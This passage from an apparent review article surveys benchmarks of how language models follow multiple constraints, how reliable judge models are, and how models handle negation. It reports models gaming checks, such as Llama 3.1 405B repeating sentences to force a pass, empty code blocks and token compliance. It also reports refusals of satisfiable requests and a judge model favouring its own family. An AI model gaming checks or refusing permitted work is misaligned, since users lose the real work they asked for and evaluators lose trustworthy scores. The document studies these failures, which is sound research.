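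*per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹*

Each added constraint thus cuts the rate to about 92% of its previous value. She fitted the formula on requests with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The formula describes the average across models much better than it describes individual models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell by about 28% with each added constraint, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell by about 2%.

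Compliance also varied by type of constraint. Models always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across requests of all lengths. They avoided a particular word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across requests of all lengths. Compliance with structural constraints fell about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on letters and words.

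Vasileva's explanation is that some constraints require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer. A sentence count depends on the whole text, for example, while a required word only has to appear once. A ban on a letter fits this explanation less well, because it also applies to every word, yet its pass rate with eight or more constraints was still about 95% of its pass rate alone. Of the genuine violations, 70.6% came in the first fifth of the answer, which suggests that models did not gradually lose track of the ban.

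The benchmark's deliberately impossible requests show which of two contradictory constraints models keep. When a request banned a letter but required words containing it, models usually included the words and broke the ban. When a request banned digits but required numbers written in digits, they usually respected the ban. Vasileva describes the second pattern as prohibitions taking priority over requirements, but in the first pattern models favored the requirement. Each direct contradiction was tested on only three topics, so these patterns are tentative.

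### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so that the all-constraints rate is approximately a product of per-constraint rates. The pooled figures do not fit this. Independence would predict

*0.407⁸ = 0.00075*

which is less than 0.1%. The observed rate, 5.7%, is about 75 times higher.

One reason is that the pooled rate mixes strong and weak models. The pooled rate of 40.7% raised to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, but GPT-5.5's rate of 80.2% gives 17%. Averaging the eighth powers of all 15 models' rates gives about 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Differences between models therefore account for a large part of the discrepancy, but the observed rate is still almost four times higher than 1.5%.

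Differences between constraints don't explain the rest. It might seem that requests made up of easy constraints would raise the average, but random draws also produce requests made up of hard ones. Suppose half the constraint types have a pass rate of 90% and half have 50%. With two independent draws, the average chance of meeting both is

*¼ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.45 + ¼ × 0.25 = 0.49*

which is exactly the square of the average rate, 70%. Easy constraints would raise the result only if they tended to appear together. The removal of impossible combinations may cause some of this, though Vasileva found no significant change in average difficulty as requests got longer.

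Successes also cluster within individual models. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met each one 85.8% of the time. If those successes were independent, it would have met all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time, as its threshold of seven implies. With five constraints, independence would give Claude Opus 4.7 a rate of 33%, but its actual rate was also at least 50%.

Vasileva measured this clustering for 601 pairs of constraints, separately for each model. The average correlation was only 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two constraints always pass or fail together. Even so small a correlation has a noticeable effect across eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. In a simple statistical model where every pair has this correlation, the predicted average for the 15 models rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

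Some pairs of constraints were much more strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.50 between writing a set number of sentences and writing an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. If the word has five letters and the model writes six sentences, it fails both. A refusal or a truncated answer can fail nearly every constraint at once, so more of the other answers satisfy every constraint than if failures were independent.

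Vasileva also compares the observed rates with a prediction that assumes constraints succeed independently, and finds that they exceed it at every length up to eleven constraints. The excess is largest, at 26.4 percentage points, for requests with one constraint, where there is no other constraint to be correlated with. The implied prediction for these requests is 44.3%, close to the 42.8% per-constraint rate over all lengths, so the comparison probably used rates that include the longer, harder requests. The excess for short requests is therefore weak evidence about whether constraints succeed together.

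The share of individual constraints that models meet falls from 70.7% to 40.7% when they are given eight. If failures were independent, that share would stay at 70.7% and only the rate of meeting every constraint would drop. Adding constraints therefore makes models worse at each one, even if no particular pair conflicts.

### What a failed check can mean

On requests that could be satisfied, refusals made up about half of the failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and less than 1% for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. When the request banned a letter, refusals made up about 90% of the failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro. These refusals broke the ban because the models used the letter when explaining why they were refusing.

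Counting refusals as failures makes sense for the user but makes models harder to compare. GPT-5.2 had an all-constraints rate of 18.8%, and some of its failures were refusals, while Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 12.4% and almost always attempted an answer.

Vasileva treated refusals by Anthropic's safety filter differently. The filter blocked 340 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, about 7.5% of the total, and she excluded them because the filter is separate from the model. If it had blocked satisfiable requests at the same rate and she had counted each blocked request as a failure, the model's all-constraints rate would have been about 46% rather than 49.6%.

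The format of the answer causes further failures. Models had to put their final answer between two tags marking where it began and ended. If the tags were missing, the program scored the entire response, so it could count words in the model's notes or find a forbidden letter in an abandoned draft. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%.

Vasileva regards missing tags as failures to follow instructions. That is fair if a company's software needs the tags to find the answer. But a person reading the essay would not mind, and a single missing tag can make a model appear to have failed several unrelated constraints.

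She also attributes DeepSeek V4 Pro's two identical rates of 22.4% to missing tags. The identical rates seem to indicate that each answer met either all of its constraints or none. The weighting probably contributes too, because requests with more constraints count for more in the per-constraint rate, and the model met 80.8% of constraints in requests with one but 11.6% in requests with twelve. This lowers the per-constraint rate towards the all-constraints rate, even if many answers to long requests complied partially.

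The token limits were also unequal. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.7 could write up to 16,384. It ranked second with that limit and tenth with the smaller one. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five when its limit was raised. Some of the apparent difficulty with many constraints therefore comes from the token limit, and the ranking partly reflects which models had a higher one.

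The checkers also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an audit disputed 10.2% of the recorded failures. In most of these, the essay itself met the constraint but an added comment broke it, such as a note that the essay avoided the letter "j". The tags were meant to solve this problem. In the final version, the checker for one ordering puzzle still failed some correct answers. These made up about 27% of a sample of failures that had come close to passing.

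Checkers can also be too lenient. When a request called for blocks of code, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty blocks. These answers complied with the wording because the constraint didn't specify what the blocks should contain, but they would have disappointed anyone who wanted code.

### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tested three possible remedies, each with three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. She compared it with a prompt that allowed the same number of tokens but did not mention planning, to separate the effect of planning from that of extra space. Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. Two of the models always followed the instruction and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed it 56% of the time, so the result was not due to models ignoring it.

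The second remedy was to ask each model to check and revise its own answer. This raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek had the most room for improvement. The comparison is approximate because some of the second attempts failed to run.

For the third remedy, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick answered each request five times, and the request counted as satisfied if any answer met every constraint. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

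*1 − (1 − p)⁵*

If five attempts at the same request were independent, a 33% success rate on one attempt would rise to about 86% for at least one success in five. The largest gains from retrying were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected under independence. The models tended to fail the same requests again, even though the wording of their five answers almost always differed.

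Where revision and retries helped, they raised the threshold by one or two constraints. Retrying five times is less practical than revision, because something has to pick out the answer that passed. The checker did that here, but a user who asked for a list of dividend shares and got five different answers would have to work out which one met the request.

### Constraints inside constraints

Vasileva's constraints form a flat list, and nearly all of them apply to the whole answer. Many requests have constraints that apply to only one part, such as "for each company, describe the main risk in at most 15 words". Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompts from software projects and found that 606 specified an output format. Of these, 68% placed at least one format requirement inside another.

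The benchmark IFHierBench has 600 requests, 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0, every constraint applies to the whole answer. One deeper request asks for a news brief in JSON, a format programs use to exchange labelled data, with a headline and a list of three bullet points. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and each bullet point can have at most 15 words.

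The checker first locates the headline, then tests only that text. If the headline is missing, every constraint on it fails. This prevents the false pass in the earlier "YoY" example, but one missing part can produce many failures.

| Model | All-constraints rate at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
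| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Every model lost at least 36 percentage points between depth 0 and depth 1. Mao and Chen attribute this to nesting, but deeper requests also contain more constraints, so the all-constraints rate would fall even if nesting made no difference. Judging from the published per-constraint averages, requests at depth 1 have about three times as many constraints as those at depth 0, and requests at depth 3 have about six times as many.

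The number of constraints is unlikely to explain the whole drop. GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate fell from 95.2% at depth 0 to 59.8% at depth 1, but in Vasileva's flat lists it fell only from 98.4% with one constraint to 92.9% with three. The tests differ in other ways, but nesting probably adds a separate difficulty, which the rule about missing parts then magnifies. A direct test would state the same constraints in flat and nested form.

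Gemini 3 Flash's per-constraint rate is higher than its all-constraints rate at every depth, but lower overall (24.1% versus 33.2%). The order reverses only because the deepest requests, where the model did worst, contain the most constraints and so carry more weight in the overall per-constraint rate. Mao and Chen instead take the reversal as a sign that the model tends to miss the structure entirely.

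Comparisons between the models also need care. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with high reasoning effort. Gemma and Qwen ran on a single graphics card in a compressed form, which can reduce a model's accuracy.

### Scores for single constraints

MOSAIC, a 2026 benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, scores each of its 21 constraints separately because an average can hide a constraint that a model almost never meets. Its 4,000 requests are for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries, and internal memos, with one to 20 constraints per request. Code checks 12 of the constraints and a judge model checks the other nine.

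The results for some of the constraints checked by code vary widely:

| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid given keywords | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 88% | 87% | 64% | 82% |
| Reach a set level of readability | 81% | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| Write the body as a list with dashes | 99% | 7% | 42% | 66% |

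Purpura and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so how much the scores vary is more useful than how high they are. A company that needs lists with dashes would learn little from DeepSeek-R1 8B's overall average.

Most of the checkers give a score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is enough to pass. For forbidden keywords, the score is the fraction of them that the answer avoids, so an answer that uses two of four banned words passes. The scores for avoiding keywords may therefore overstate how often models avoided every banned word.

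Purpura and colleagues also found constraints that interfere with each other, which complicates Vasileva's finding that particular pairs hardly do. In most models, answers that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the readability target. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was -0.28. Some of the keywords, such as "noise cancellation", contain long words, which lower the readability score. Vasileva's constraints mostly concern form, and she removed combinations that were provably impossible. Interference may be more common when constraints affect the content.

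The two benchmarks also gave different results on the order of constraints. In MOSAIC, the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were more likely to follow constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with those near the end. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect, with an average correlation of 0.029. Position may matter more in longer lists, since MOSAIC's go up to 20 constraints and hers stop at 12, but the two benchmarks also tested different models.

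### Letter counts and dividends

Programs can check much of what developers need. Mao and Chen cite a study of developers' prompts in which over 80% of the output constraints could be verified objectively, such as a specified length, format or set of required fields. Developers often pass an answer on to other software, which may stop working if a field is missing. Someone asking for investment advice, by contrast, cares more about what the answer means.

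Vasileva considered but excluded constraints on meaning, such as a formal tone throughout, a new argument in each paragraph, and factual accuracy. Code cannot check these from the text alone, and she was concerned that a judge model would itself become less reliable as constraints accumulated. Her results therefore cannot show how quickly models lose track of semantic constraints.

A model's failure to count letters is a poor predictor of whether it will respect a constraint like "dividend-oriented," because the two tasks require different abilities. Models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so they don't work with the letters directly. A model could miscount letters and still know which companies pay dividends.

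A model that satisfies constraints on form may still fail constraints on content. When a user asks for dividend shares, the model needs correct information about companies and has to let the constraint override its default recommendations. Constraints on form rarely test either ability. A model can shorten a list of growth shares to exactly 50 words, remove every comma and put it in JSON without changing any of the recommendations.

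Models can also pass a formal test by taking a shortcut. One of Vasileva's requests was for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote seven different sentences and counted the words as it revised them, but it failed because two of the three pairs that had to match were off by one word. The program ranked the two models correctly by the stated constraint, but a reader would probably have preferred Claude's answer.

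## Benchmarks scored by a judge model or a person

Vasileva left out constraints such as a formal tone because code can't check them. Someone has to read each answer and decide whether it meets the constraint. Paying people to do this for thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a judge model instead.

### Splitting a request into questions

Suppose a user wants a note telling the neighbours about building work. It should apologise for the noise, explain why the work is necessary, avoid technical terms and sound friendly. A tester turns each constraint into a yes-or-no question, and the judge answers all four after reading the request and the note:

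| Question | Judge's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the note apologise for the noise? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it explain why the work is necessary? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it avoid technical terms? | No, it mentions a "load-bearing lintel" | 0 |
| Does it sound friendly? | Yes | 1 |

*(1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 75%*

The note adds nothing to the all-constraints rate, because it missed one constraint.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced this calculation in *InFoBench* as the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. Their benchmark has 500 requests and 2,250 questions. One request calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, and a single two-sentence review is enough for a "no".

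Testers had often given each answer a single overall score or picked the better of two answers. Qin and colleagues had three experts rate the same answers twice, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then using the questions into which each request had been split. The experts agreed more when they used the questions, particularly on the harder requests. GPT-4 was also accurate and much cheaper than the experts, so the researchers used it to score the whole benchmark. But splitting a request into questions doesn't make its vague words precise. One of the easier requests is for a questionnaire that is "helpful" to hotel guests, and the researchers concede that people disagree about what that means.

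FollowBench (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added controlled difficulty levels. According to *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), it starts from one instruction and adds constraints at each level. The underlying task stays the same, so a lower score at a higher level probably comes from the added constraints rather than from a harder subject.

### ComplexIF

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on constraints a program can check and on semantic constraints. Each task is a conversation in which the user states constraints at different points, and only the model's final reply counts. The benchmark includes a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which removes impossible requests.

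The program-checked half has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints each, taken from IFBench. The judged half has 1,471 tasks and 10,003 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply keeps a persona or suits an audience. Programs answered about a fifth of these questions. Three judge models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, each answered the rest, and the scores are averages over the three.

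| Model | Program-checked half: all-constraints rate | Program-checked half: per-constraint rate | Judged half: all-constraints rate | Judged half: per-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 61.6% | 72.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 50.5% | 70.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 43.9% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 42.7% | 64.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 40.2% | 65.3% | 91.0% |
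| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 38.3% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 38.4% | 69.7% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5% | 36.1% | 61.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 34.1% | 63.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1% | 31.8% | 61.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 30.4% | 60.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8% | 27.3% | 56.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 26.6% | 53.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 23.7% | 55.4% | 86.6% |

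Even the strongest model met every constraint on fewer than half of the program-checked tasks. On the judged half, models met about nine in ten constraints, but each task has almost seven on average, so models missed at least one in 23 to 47% of the tasks.

These figures don't show that constraints on meaning are easier than constraints on form. Many of the program-checked constraints are deliberately awkward. The hardest requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The judged half includes ordinary requests, such as using at least one hashtag, and a model may satisfy some of those even if they aren't stated. The judges may also have missed violations.

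The models rank similarly on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the five proprietary models, which reasoned before answering, and the nine open-weight models, eight of which had reasoning switched off. Among the proprietary models alone, the correlation is 0.5, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's all-constraints rate on the program-checked half from 22.3% to 37.6%, which would have put it second in the table.

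Xu and colleagues give an example of the top-scoring model on each half failing on the other half. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a poem in which each sentence began with the last word of the previous one, but it followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro played a social media adviser under a system prompt that limited its knowledge of trends to early 2023 and required it to admit this if necessary. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, it confidently supplied "the absolute latest playbook".

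Models satisfied every constraint less often when there were more of them. On the program-checked half, the average all-constraints rate fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three. On the judged half, it fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three questions to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20. Conversations with ten user messages were no harder than those with four.

Unlike in Vasileva's tests, the program-checked per-constraint rate did not fall as constraints were added, but stayed between 33 and 40%. The tasks had only one to three constraints, and the way they were selected may have hidden a decline. A combination of several hard constraints is less likely to survive the eight attempts, so the remaining tasks with more constraints probably contain easier ones.

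### How often judges are wrong

The choice of judge changed the scores in ComplexIF. For the same replies, the all-constraints rate on the judged half, averaged over the 14 models, was 68.1% according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.2% according to GPT-5.5. The judges still ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

Opus 4.6, one of the three judges, also scored its own replies. It scored itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and the other models 2 to 7 points higher. This could be a preference for its own family's style. Opus 4.6 still came first under each of the other judges, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 1.6 points in GPT-5.5's scores.

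On single questions, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed 94.5% of the time. That sounds high, but each judge answered "yes" to about 90% of the questions, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.945 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.63*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The other two pairs of judges had kappas of 0.53 and 0.57. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires human labels.

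Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, collected such labels for 6,011 answers to 842 requests. They used an F1 score to measure how well judges detect violations. This score combines the share of real violations the judge catches with the share of its reported violations that are real, and a score of 1 means both shares are 100%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, GPT-5.1 scored 0.610, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.496, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.151.

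A separate group of people scored 0.744 on the same task, not far above the best judge. Some of the remaining error probably comes from constraints that people interpret differently. The gap between judges and people was widest for constraints on style and on the situation the answer should fit. Judges did better on number and format constraints, which code can often check without a judge.

Lee and colleagues had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met, then compared these labels with the verdicts of seven judge models. Some models were tested both with and without reasoning, which made eleven configurations in all. The judges matched the human labels 77 to 86% of the time. Because people had marked 555 of the constraints as met, a judge that marked every constraint as met would have scored 85%, and eight of the eleven configurations scored lower.

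A judge that always answered "yes" would never find a violation, so Lee and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores for the three labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.637, while always answering "yes" would score about 0.31. Judges did worst on constraints that were partly met, which they labelled "met" more often than "partly met". Such a judge could easily pass a list in which only three of five companies pay dividends.

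A judge model can also give different verdicts when the same evaluation is repeated. Lee and colleagues ran each evaluation five times with some randomness in the output. Verdicts changed on 5.2% of constraints for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

Other researchers are more confident in judge models. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) argues that judging whether a reply satisfies a constraint from a conversation is much easier than writing such a reply, and reports high agreement between its judge and two people. Purpura and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini, the judge in MOSAIC, against two experts on 250 answers and consider its agreement of 0.82 with one expert sufficient, although the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested judges on 500 constraints, each with one answer written to satisfy it and one to violate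 it, and concludes that models can judge adherence reliably.

These results don't contradict the weaker ones. A violation is probably more obvious in an answer written to break a constraint than in one from a model that tried to comply and nearly succeeded. Wen and colleagues found that judging gets harder as the models writing the answers get stronger. High overall agreement is also easy to reach when most answers comply, as with the "yes" judge.

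### Do more constraints cause more errors?

The evidence is mixed on whether judges become less reliable as the number of constraints grows. Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked answers less accurately when requests had more constraints. Lee and colleagues repeated the judgments and found that most judges changed their verdicts most often when there were only two constraints. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, saw no clear trend between two and ten constraints.

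Verdicts on whole answers can become less reliable as the number of constraints grows, even if the error rate for each constraint stays the same. If errors are independent, a judge that is right about each constraint 95% of the time is right about all of them only 66% of the time when there are eight.

A judge model's reliability may depend more on the length of the material than on the number of questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compared judge models with human labels on 200 cases. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log.

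If a tester knows how often a judge errs, it is possible to correct the average score. Suppose the judge passes a share *t* of the answers that comply and a share *f* of those that don't. If the true compliance rate is *r*, then

*observed rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)*

*r = (observed rate − f) ÷ (t − f)*

A judge that passes 95% of compliant answers (*t*) and 40% of non-compliant ones (*f*) will report 84% compliance when the true rate is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers, which matters because a judge may be more lenient towards some models than others. This kind of correction improves the average but can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

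### Fluent answers and superficial compliance

A well-written answer can mislead a judge. Lee and colleagues cite LLMBar, a 2024 benchmark in which judges sometimes preferred the more polished of two answers even though it followed the instruction less closely. Newer judges seem to resist this better, since Wen and colleagues report that strong models now score near the maximum on LLMBar.

Judge models can also accept an answer just because it is on topic. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge's scores with human ratings and found 176 cases in which the judge rated the relation between instruction and answer as strong but people rated it as weak. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the answer defined the word "belief". People regarded this as a failure to follow the instruction, which is debatable because the instruction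 doesn't specify a particular belief.

Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, looked for answers that comply only on the surface. For example, a model asked for a story with a happy ending could just add the sentence "this story has a happy ending". The researchers gave models writing tasks with 39 constraints each, and a judge checked the articles. Another model then shortened each article to a quarter of its length, and the judge checked the summaries. When the constraints came from a single news article, GPT-5 Mini's full articles met 89.7% of them, but the summaries met 48.4%.

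The difference overstates superficial compliance because some constraints concern details that a good summary may leave out, such as what students chanted at a protest. When Sharma and colleagues used more general constraints, shared by two similar articles, the summary met 65.7% of them.

They also found that articles a model wrote without being given the constraints already satisfied 50 to 60% of the general ones, and 20 to 30% of those taken from a single article. A model can therefore have a high per-constraint rate even if the constraints barely changed its answer. As with the portfolio's dividend yield, testers need to compare the rate with the default.

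### Facts the judge does not have

If a user asks only for shares that pay a dividend, a judge model that reads only the reply can't verify that each one does. When the reply lists a company under "Reliable income", the judge can rely only on that label and its own training data, which may be out of date. The model that wrote the list may have the same wrong information, and then the judge will accept the error.

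The studies that measured judge accuracy mostly left out constraints that take outside knowledge to check. Xu and colleagues had a model write the questions for ComplexIF and required that a reader could answer each one by looking at the response. Wen and colleagues removed requests that needed highly specialised knowledge. Lee and colleagues left out types of task that tend to depend on background knowledge missing from the prompt. Their results therefore probably overstate how accurately a judge can check a constraint like "dividend-oriented".

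The obvious remedy is to give the judge the facts. *RAVEL* (2026), which evaluates writing, found that a high-quality reference text did more than any other part of the judge's instructions to align its preferences with people's. In one type of task, the reference improved consistency with human preferences by 36%. For factual questions, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the judge the correct answer, but warns that weaker judges may still accept wrong answers that are excessively long. For the dividend request, a tester could supply each company's payment record, so the judge would only have to compare the list with those records.

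### Combining a judge with code and logic

Su and colleagues built a system called NSVIF that uses a judge only where code won't do. Suppose a request calls for a cheerful text about education, with a summary if it is longer than 200 words. The system handles it in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the constraints and writes down how they relate. Here, the text must be cheerful and about education, and it must either have at most 200 words or include a summary.
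2. The model sorts the constraints into program-checkable ones, such as the word count, and semantic ones, such as the tone.
3. It writes a short Python program for each program-checkable constraint and a separate question to a judge model for each semantic one.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results and determines whether the answer satisfies the whole request.

The system also reports which constraint failed and why. To test it, Su and colleagues compiled 820 answers to English writing requests, of which 391 satisfied every constraint and 429 did not. They compared it with an ordinary judge that used the same language model. The F1 score here is for recognising answers that comply:

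| Language model | Ordinary judge | NSVIF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 37.3% |

With GPT-4.1, the ordinary judge passed 347 of the 429 answers that violated the request, and NSVIF passed 23. Accepting every answer would have scored about 65%, and the ordinary judge did barely better. The judge often estimated the number of words instead of counting them.

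A version of NSVIF with the logical formula but no Python checks reached 84.0% with GPT-4.1. So about 15 of the 26 points gained came from separating the constraints and combining the verdicts with logic, and the other 11 came from checking with code. A judge prompted to debate the constraints in several roles reached 78.9%, so better prompting alone can produce part of the gain.

The system needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 requests. For example, to decide whether a text was about education, it wrote a program that searched for the word "education". Even GPT-4.1 sometimes altered the answer while copying it into the checker, which caused all 23 undetected violations.

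The test also favours this approach because code can check eight of its ten types of constraint. The other two are topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because people disagree about them least. The gain would probably be smaller on requests that depend mostly on meaning, because NSVIF still relies on a judge for those constraints. When NSVIF used GPT-4.1, it rejected a good answer in 18 cases, and the judge's errors caused 12 of them.

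For the dividend request, the system could count the five shares reliably but would still need a judge to decide whether they were dividend-oriented. Su and colleagues let users add their own checkers, so a developer could write one that looks up each company's dividends and applies a minimum yield, so that the judge wouldn't have to guess what the companies pay.

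## Experiments on instructions that say what not to do

A user who adds "none from energy companies" to a request needs the model to work out what the phrase rules out and then keep it out of the answer. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately. They use short questions containing "not" to test comprehension, and requests that forbid a word to test compliance.

### Questions with "not" in them

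Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, counted how often models answer questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" with the one wrong answer, "Madrid". They took questions about facts, logical relations and images from six existing benchmarks and used a program to produce up to four negated versions of each, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After a judge model filtered out faulty versions, 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions remained.

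Each model answered the original and the negated question separately. Yoon and colleagues, like Farajidizaji and Raina, counted only the cases in which the original answer was correct. They also checked whether a changed answer was still the right kind of answer, such as another city.

| Model | Correct on the original question | Repeated that answer under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
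|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |

The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested, but its decisions on a sample of Gemma's answers matched those of three people 96% of the time. The questions are a bigger problem, because hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer as if it weren't there. A model is much less likely to treat the "no" in "no energy companies" as a mistake. The range of 37 to 71% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models break prohibitions.

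Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also tended to give particular answers to negated questions, and they changed their answer less often when they had to avoid one of those answers. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34.2% of those cases, compared with 53.2% of the others.

To explain this, Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models. A language model processes its prompt in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities.

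The proposed mechanism has two parts. Under negation, some attention heads retrieve the original answer more weakly. Meanwhile, other heads strengthen the general kind of answer (a city), and units in the feed-forward networks promote particular candidates such as "Paris". In Gemma 3 12B, one head's attention to words that point to the answer, like "Spain", fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. Doubling the changes in the selected feed-forward units cut the repetition rate in failed cases from 100% to 58.6%.

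Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of how people handle negation, in which people use the original answer to decide what to exclude. In the models, the promoted candidate depends little on which answer is forbidden.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that "not" shifts the probabilities in the right direction, even though the final answers are often wrong. According to Yoon and colleagues, the paper attributes these errors to a separate shortcut in the late layers that overrides the shift, whereas they think the shift itself is often too weak.

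Some models may ignore the word "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) presented models with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store". Open models disagreed 80% of the time, as if the statements recommended the action. When the statements said "should", these models endorsed the action 29% of the time, so they presumably disagreed about 71% of the time. The "not" barely changed their answers. They may have overlooked it, or they may disagree with almost any statement that mentions wrongdoing. Commercial models did much better.

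Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training objective, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It takes the change that negation already causes in the logits and amplifies it:

*target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)*

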